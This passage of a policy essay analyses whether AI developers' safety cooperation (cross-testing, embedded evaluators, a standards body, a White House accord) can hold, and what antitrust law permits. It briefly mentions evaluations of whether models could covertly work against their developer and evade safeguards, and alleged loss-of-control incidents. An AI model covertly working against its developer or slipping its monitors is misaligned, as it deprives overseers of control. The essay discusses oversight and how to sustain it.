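The Information reported on 21 September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had come close to a cross-testing deal. Other outlets then disagreed about whether the talks were continuing. Rai and Mint described them as ongoing, while Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

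Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of the reporting, so his account is third-hand. But it fits The Information's headline, in which the companies "neared" a deal, and its introduction, which places the idea in the recent past. No later report seems to have settled the question, and neither company appears to have announced an agreement.

Under the reported terms, each firm would notice at once if its partner cut off API access, and a court could award damages. Careless testing is harder to prove, so a firm whose partner tested carelessly would have to rely on threatening to withdraw its own testers. That threat is probably weaker than it sounds, because the models are already on sale and independent evaluators can test them too.

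Ehsan suggests that the companies' lawyers might have objected because the tests would make distillation easier and a documented warning could become evidence in court, but nobody has confirmed this. Musk said that if a laboratory released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous".

This kind of liability weakens the threat of withdrawal, because a partner that stops testing also stops producing evidence that could be used against the firm. Suppose a thorough report adds an expected legal cost of 2 a round for the firm that receives it. In the running example, that firm then gets 4 if both test properly and 8 if it alone skimps, since its partner's report still arrives. It gets 2, as before, if neither tests. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain proper testing rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and with a legal cost of 4 no discount factor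 would be high enough.

The law could remove this effect by treating a firm that avoided outside tests as harshly as one that ignored a warning. Every payoff would then fall by the same amount, and the threshold would return to 0.50. Ehsan reaches a similar conclusion without the formula, arguing that cross-testing almost certainly cannot stay voluntary.

### A forum and a planned standards body

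The industry already has a channel for sharing findings, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit after making voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023, according to *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

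A member that withholds a finding is hard to catch because the others do not know the finding exists. They might learn of it later from an incident, a former employee or their own tests. They could then share less with that member or ask it to leave, but there appears to be no public record of the Forum punishing a member.

The arrangement may need little punishment to sustain it. Producing a safety finding is expensive, but warning other firms about an attacker takes little effort, and the attacker may use what it learned from one company against the next. If a firm benefits from warning others, it will do so even if the firms interact only once. Firms are more tempted to withhold findings that would embarrass them or help a rival build a better model.

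OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also been planning a body that might be able to impose penalties. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies are modelling the body on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that they had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they now hope to launch the body by early 2027 without that oversight.

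The lack of government oversight matters for the second premise, that withdrawal hurts the firm that breaks the agreement. FINRA can fine and expel its members, and federal law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to belong to it, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. An AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep selling its models, and would mainly lose the other members' help and some of its reputation. King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry gives little reason to expect a standards body without effective penalties to hold its members to their commitments.

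### Pledges that one company made alone

Anthropic once promised to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The change reflects a fear of cooperating alone, since a company that pauses while its rivals continue may lose customers without making the world much safer. But the new condition is not a punishment strategy, because a rival that catches up releases Anthropic from the pledge even if that rival has kept every promise. To deter rivals from racing, the pledge would have to depend on whether they also pause, rather than on how close behind they are.

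Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether Anthropic had broken the revised pledge, because they cannot see how far ahead its unreleased models are. Customers or employees might leave if they thought it had acted in bad faith. Rivals have no obvious way to punish Anthropic, and those that value their own position in the race may prefer that it does not pause.

Anthropic has taken at least one commercially risky step without waiting for its competitors. In August 2026, it planned to keep data from users of its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the company's warning that this posed real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI was meanwhile previewing a safety system that would not retain eligible business customers'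 data.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within days to match the commitment. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work.

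ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Depending on the task, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and partly trained models, and can talk to the staff responsible.

| Evaluator | Its task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it |
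| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find faults |

These evaluators can see much that a rival using an API cannot. But a developer can make its promise depend on a rival's conduct only if it learns what the evaluator saw, and evaluators' right to publish has been disputed. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". As recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

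Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose major redactions.

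To protect trade secrets, the companies have considered barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This could remove an important advantage of outside evaluation, which is that a single team can give both firms the same verdict on whether each has kept its word. A delay between assignments might protect some secrets while preserving more of that advantage, but findings from different months would be harder to compare.

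Independence is another problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profit evaluators, who would use their own funds.

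Evaluators also need developers' employees to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, an evaluator will learn less if staff fear being dismissed for speaking to it.

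An evaluator that finds a broken promise can publish its findings or resign publicly. A rival company has a weaker response. If Anthropic sent its evaluators away, OpenAI could do the same, but Anthropic would lose little directly because OpenAI's evaluators were not working for it. The two companies made matching pledges, but neither can punish the other much by withdrawing its own, so the pledges do not satisfy the second premise.

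### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are parties to a voluntary accord with the Trump administration, which leading companies signed at the White House in late September. The accord includes a commitment to independent outside auditors. CNA reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates for several steps.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
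| Announce a process for controls that monitor models and stop them entering systems in unexpected ways | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 (a target) |

Deadlines make some breaches easy to detect, since anyone can ask a company on 1 January to name its auditor. It is much harder to tell whether the auditor is competent, or whether the internal standards are strict enough to change anything.

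Common dates also reduce the risk of acting alone, because a firm that hires an auditor in December can expect its competitors to do so in the same month. This helps if each firm is willing to act but afraid of going first. Common dates do not deter a firm that would gain by hiring a weak auditor while the others hired good ones.

The companies owe these steps mainly to the government, and the White House statement, as reported, specifies no penalty. Other signatories could respond to a missed date by missing their own, but that would hardly punish the first company. The government could investigate a company that fell behind or embarrass it publicly. However, President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" two weeks before the signing, so the companies may doubt that he would do much.

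Courts and other agencies may exert more pressure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had opened an industry-wide inquiry by the time of the signing. In November, California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A company facing such cases has a reason to hire a credible auditor even if none of its rivals does.

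### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without examining their effects in each case. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", examining whether the agreement harms competition overall.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes between exchanging technical information about threats and coordinating the pace of development or the timing of releases. The table applies that distinction to terms a testing agreement might include. It is a rough guide, since the result would depend on the facts.

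| What the firms agree to do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of attacks and vulnerabilities | Low | They need not discuss prices, customers or plans |
| Test each other's commercial models | Probably low | Each still decides what to sell and when |
| Delay a release until the partner has finished its tests | Higher | The agreement affects when a product reaches customers |
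| Slow the development of new models together | Highest | The agreement limits competition to improve the product |

Another risk of a duty to wait for test results is that a firm could delay its rival's release by testing slowly. A fixed time limit would help with both problems, since the developer could release its model once the time had passed.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California over what they regard as an agreement of the last kind. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, allege an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly. They seek an injunction and triple damages. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) identifies paid subscribers as the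 people who might have been harmed.

The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

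The repeated-game model treats firms that have made an agreement the same as firms that just expect each other to respond in a certain way, but the legal case depends on the difference. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint needs more than parallel conduct to suggest one. Public endorsements of a slower pace might be evidence of an agreement, or each company might have decided separately that caution was wise.

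Cooper and Kühn's experiment suggests that clear threats made in advance help players sustain cooperation, but a clear exchange of promises also helps prove in court that firms had an agreement. Cross-testing avoids part of this problem for AI developers because they would sign a contract openly, so a court would have to decide only whether the contract restrained competition.

### Guidance or an exemption

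American antitrust officials have offered to discuss safety work but have shown little enthusiasm for exempting it from antitrust law. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and accused AI companies of seeking barriers to entry.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, told the laboratories that anyone with a concern "would get a meeting". He also referred to a 2014 statement on cybersecurity in which his department and the FTC explained that companies could share technical details of cyber threats, such as the signature of an attack, with little antitrust risk if they designed the exchange properly. These details did not include prices, output or business plans.

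A similar statement on AI could cover much of what a testing agreement needs. Developers could also submit a proposed contract to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the contract. Both would guide the agencies' staff, but neither would stop consumers from suing. A court might find the agencies' reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

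The companies have taken different positions on an antitrust waiver. Amodei wanted a narrow one, while Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request by AI companies for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

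Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, but Congress was unlikely to pass it before the end of the year. Because the exemption covers information sharing, it would help a forum more than it would protect an agreement to delay releases.

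Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One warned that industries have often adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the society defended its ban on price bidding between members by arguing that competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence.

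Developers would therefore be unwise to argue that a restriction on competition is lawful because it makes AI safer. They would do better to show that cross-testing improves their products, helps customers judge them and leaves each firm free to compete.

### Whether expulsion is a boycott

A firm in a two-firm testing agreement can withdraw permanently with little antitrust risk, because a company acting alone is generally free to stop dealing with another. If several developers jointly expel one that has breached, their decision is an agreement between competitors, and the expelled firm could challenge it as a group boycott.

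The closest precedent may be *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A purchasing cooperative of about a hundred office-supply retailers expelled a member without a hearing and later said that the member had failed to report a change of ownership. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal and that the rule of reason applied unless the expelled firm first showed that the cooperative had market power or controlled something essential for competition.

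A group containing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might well have market power. Its tests might be essential if customers such as banks and hospitals bought only models that the group had tested, because an expelled developer could then lose much of its business. For a firm in the running example, this loss might lower P from 2 to 0 and the firm's threshold from 0.50 to 0.40. Expulsion would then deter breach better, but it would also look more like an illegal boycott.

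In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas-burner maker alleged that an industry association had refused to approve its product after unfair tests, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. The case suggests that developers should limit any punishment to the testing arrangement itself. If they also agreed to deny an expelled firm computing power or customers, a safety purpose probably wouldn't protect them from antitrust liability.

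A group could reduce the risk by publishing its rules in advance and giving the accused firm a hearing before an independent evaluator. It could also suspend the firm only for a fixed period and keep sending it urgent warnings. Or the evaluator could publish its verdict and let each member decide whether to keep testing the firm. That would make the punishment less certain, and a court might still infer an agreement if the members had all promised to respond the same way.

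### The charge that safety pacts protect incumbents

Ferguson's suspicion has support outside the government. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", though it also proposes ways to structure safety talks. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

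The concern is reasonable even if the companies are sincere about safety. Ehsan points out that mandatory cross-testing would raise the fixed cost of releasing a leading model, which large firms can absorb more easily. Two dominant laboratories that certified each other might also keep newcomers out without making their own models much safer.

Defenders reply that competitors in other industries already cooperate on safety. Lehane gave the example of airlines. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the antitrust division, says the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security, so the companies need no exemption for it. He also says they do not need to coordinate to make safe products.

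How a group treats newcomers helps show its purpose. Firms that want to pool safety findings should admit any developer that will do its share, while firms that want to protect their market position would prefer to keep newcomers out or make membership expensive. A group could answer much of the criticism by charging fees that rise with a member's revenue and by publishing its test methods, but neither measure would help if the tests favoured the founders' models.

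The charge is strongest against a joint slowdown, which could directly preserve the leaders' position. It is weaker against cross-testing of models already on sale, which does not restrict outsiders or require anyone to delay a product. Even then, a certificate from two famous laboratories might lead customers to avoid other developers.

### Other explanations for the cooperation

Firms may keep safety promises because they fear that rivals would otherwise withdraw, or because they fear lawsuits, bad publicity or government action. The table compares these explanations for the main cases.

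| What happened | Repeated-game explanation | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models seriously in 2025 | Each wanted another round | Both published their reports, so poor work would have been embarrassing |
| Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access | It punished a breach to deter another | It enforced the terms of a commercial contract |
| OpenAI matched the embedded-evaluator pledge | It was willing to cooperate if Anthropic did | Both companies faced public alarm about the same incidents |
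| Six companies accepted common deadlines under the Accord | Each acted because it expected the others to act | The government asked them all to do so |

The alternative explanations are at least as good in every row of the table. OpenAI linked its November contracts to the Accord, which is some direct evidence that government played a role. ITPro writes that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but the statement it quotes says only that the work supports the company's commitments.

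To distinguish the explanations, we would need to know how a developer responds when its partner's conduct changes. If reciprocity matters, a developer should test less carefully after discovering that its partner has skimped. If a developer mainly fears lawsuits from its own customers, its partner's carelessness should make less difference. The 2025 exercise cannot show this because it had only one round.

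In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training work because of safety concerns, while Anthropic said it saw no current need to do the same. This is a little evidence that developers also act for reasons of their own, since OpenAI slowed its work for safety when its closest rival did not. Neither company had promised the other a pause, so the episode is not evidence of how they would respond to a breach.

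The Accord's deadlines could provide a somewhat better test. If one company has no auditor by the end of December and the others then dismiss theirs, reciprocity might be the reason, although they might also have concluded that the government did not care. If the others keep their auditors, they probably have reasons that do not depend on what their rivals do.
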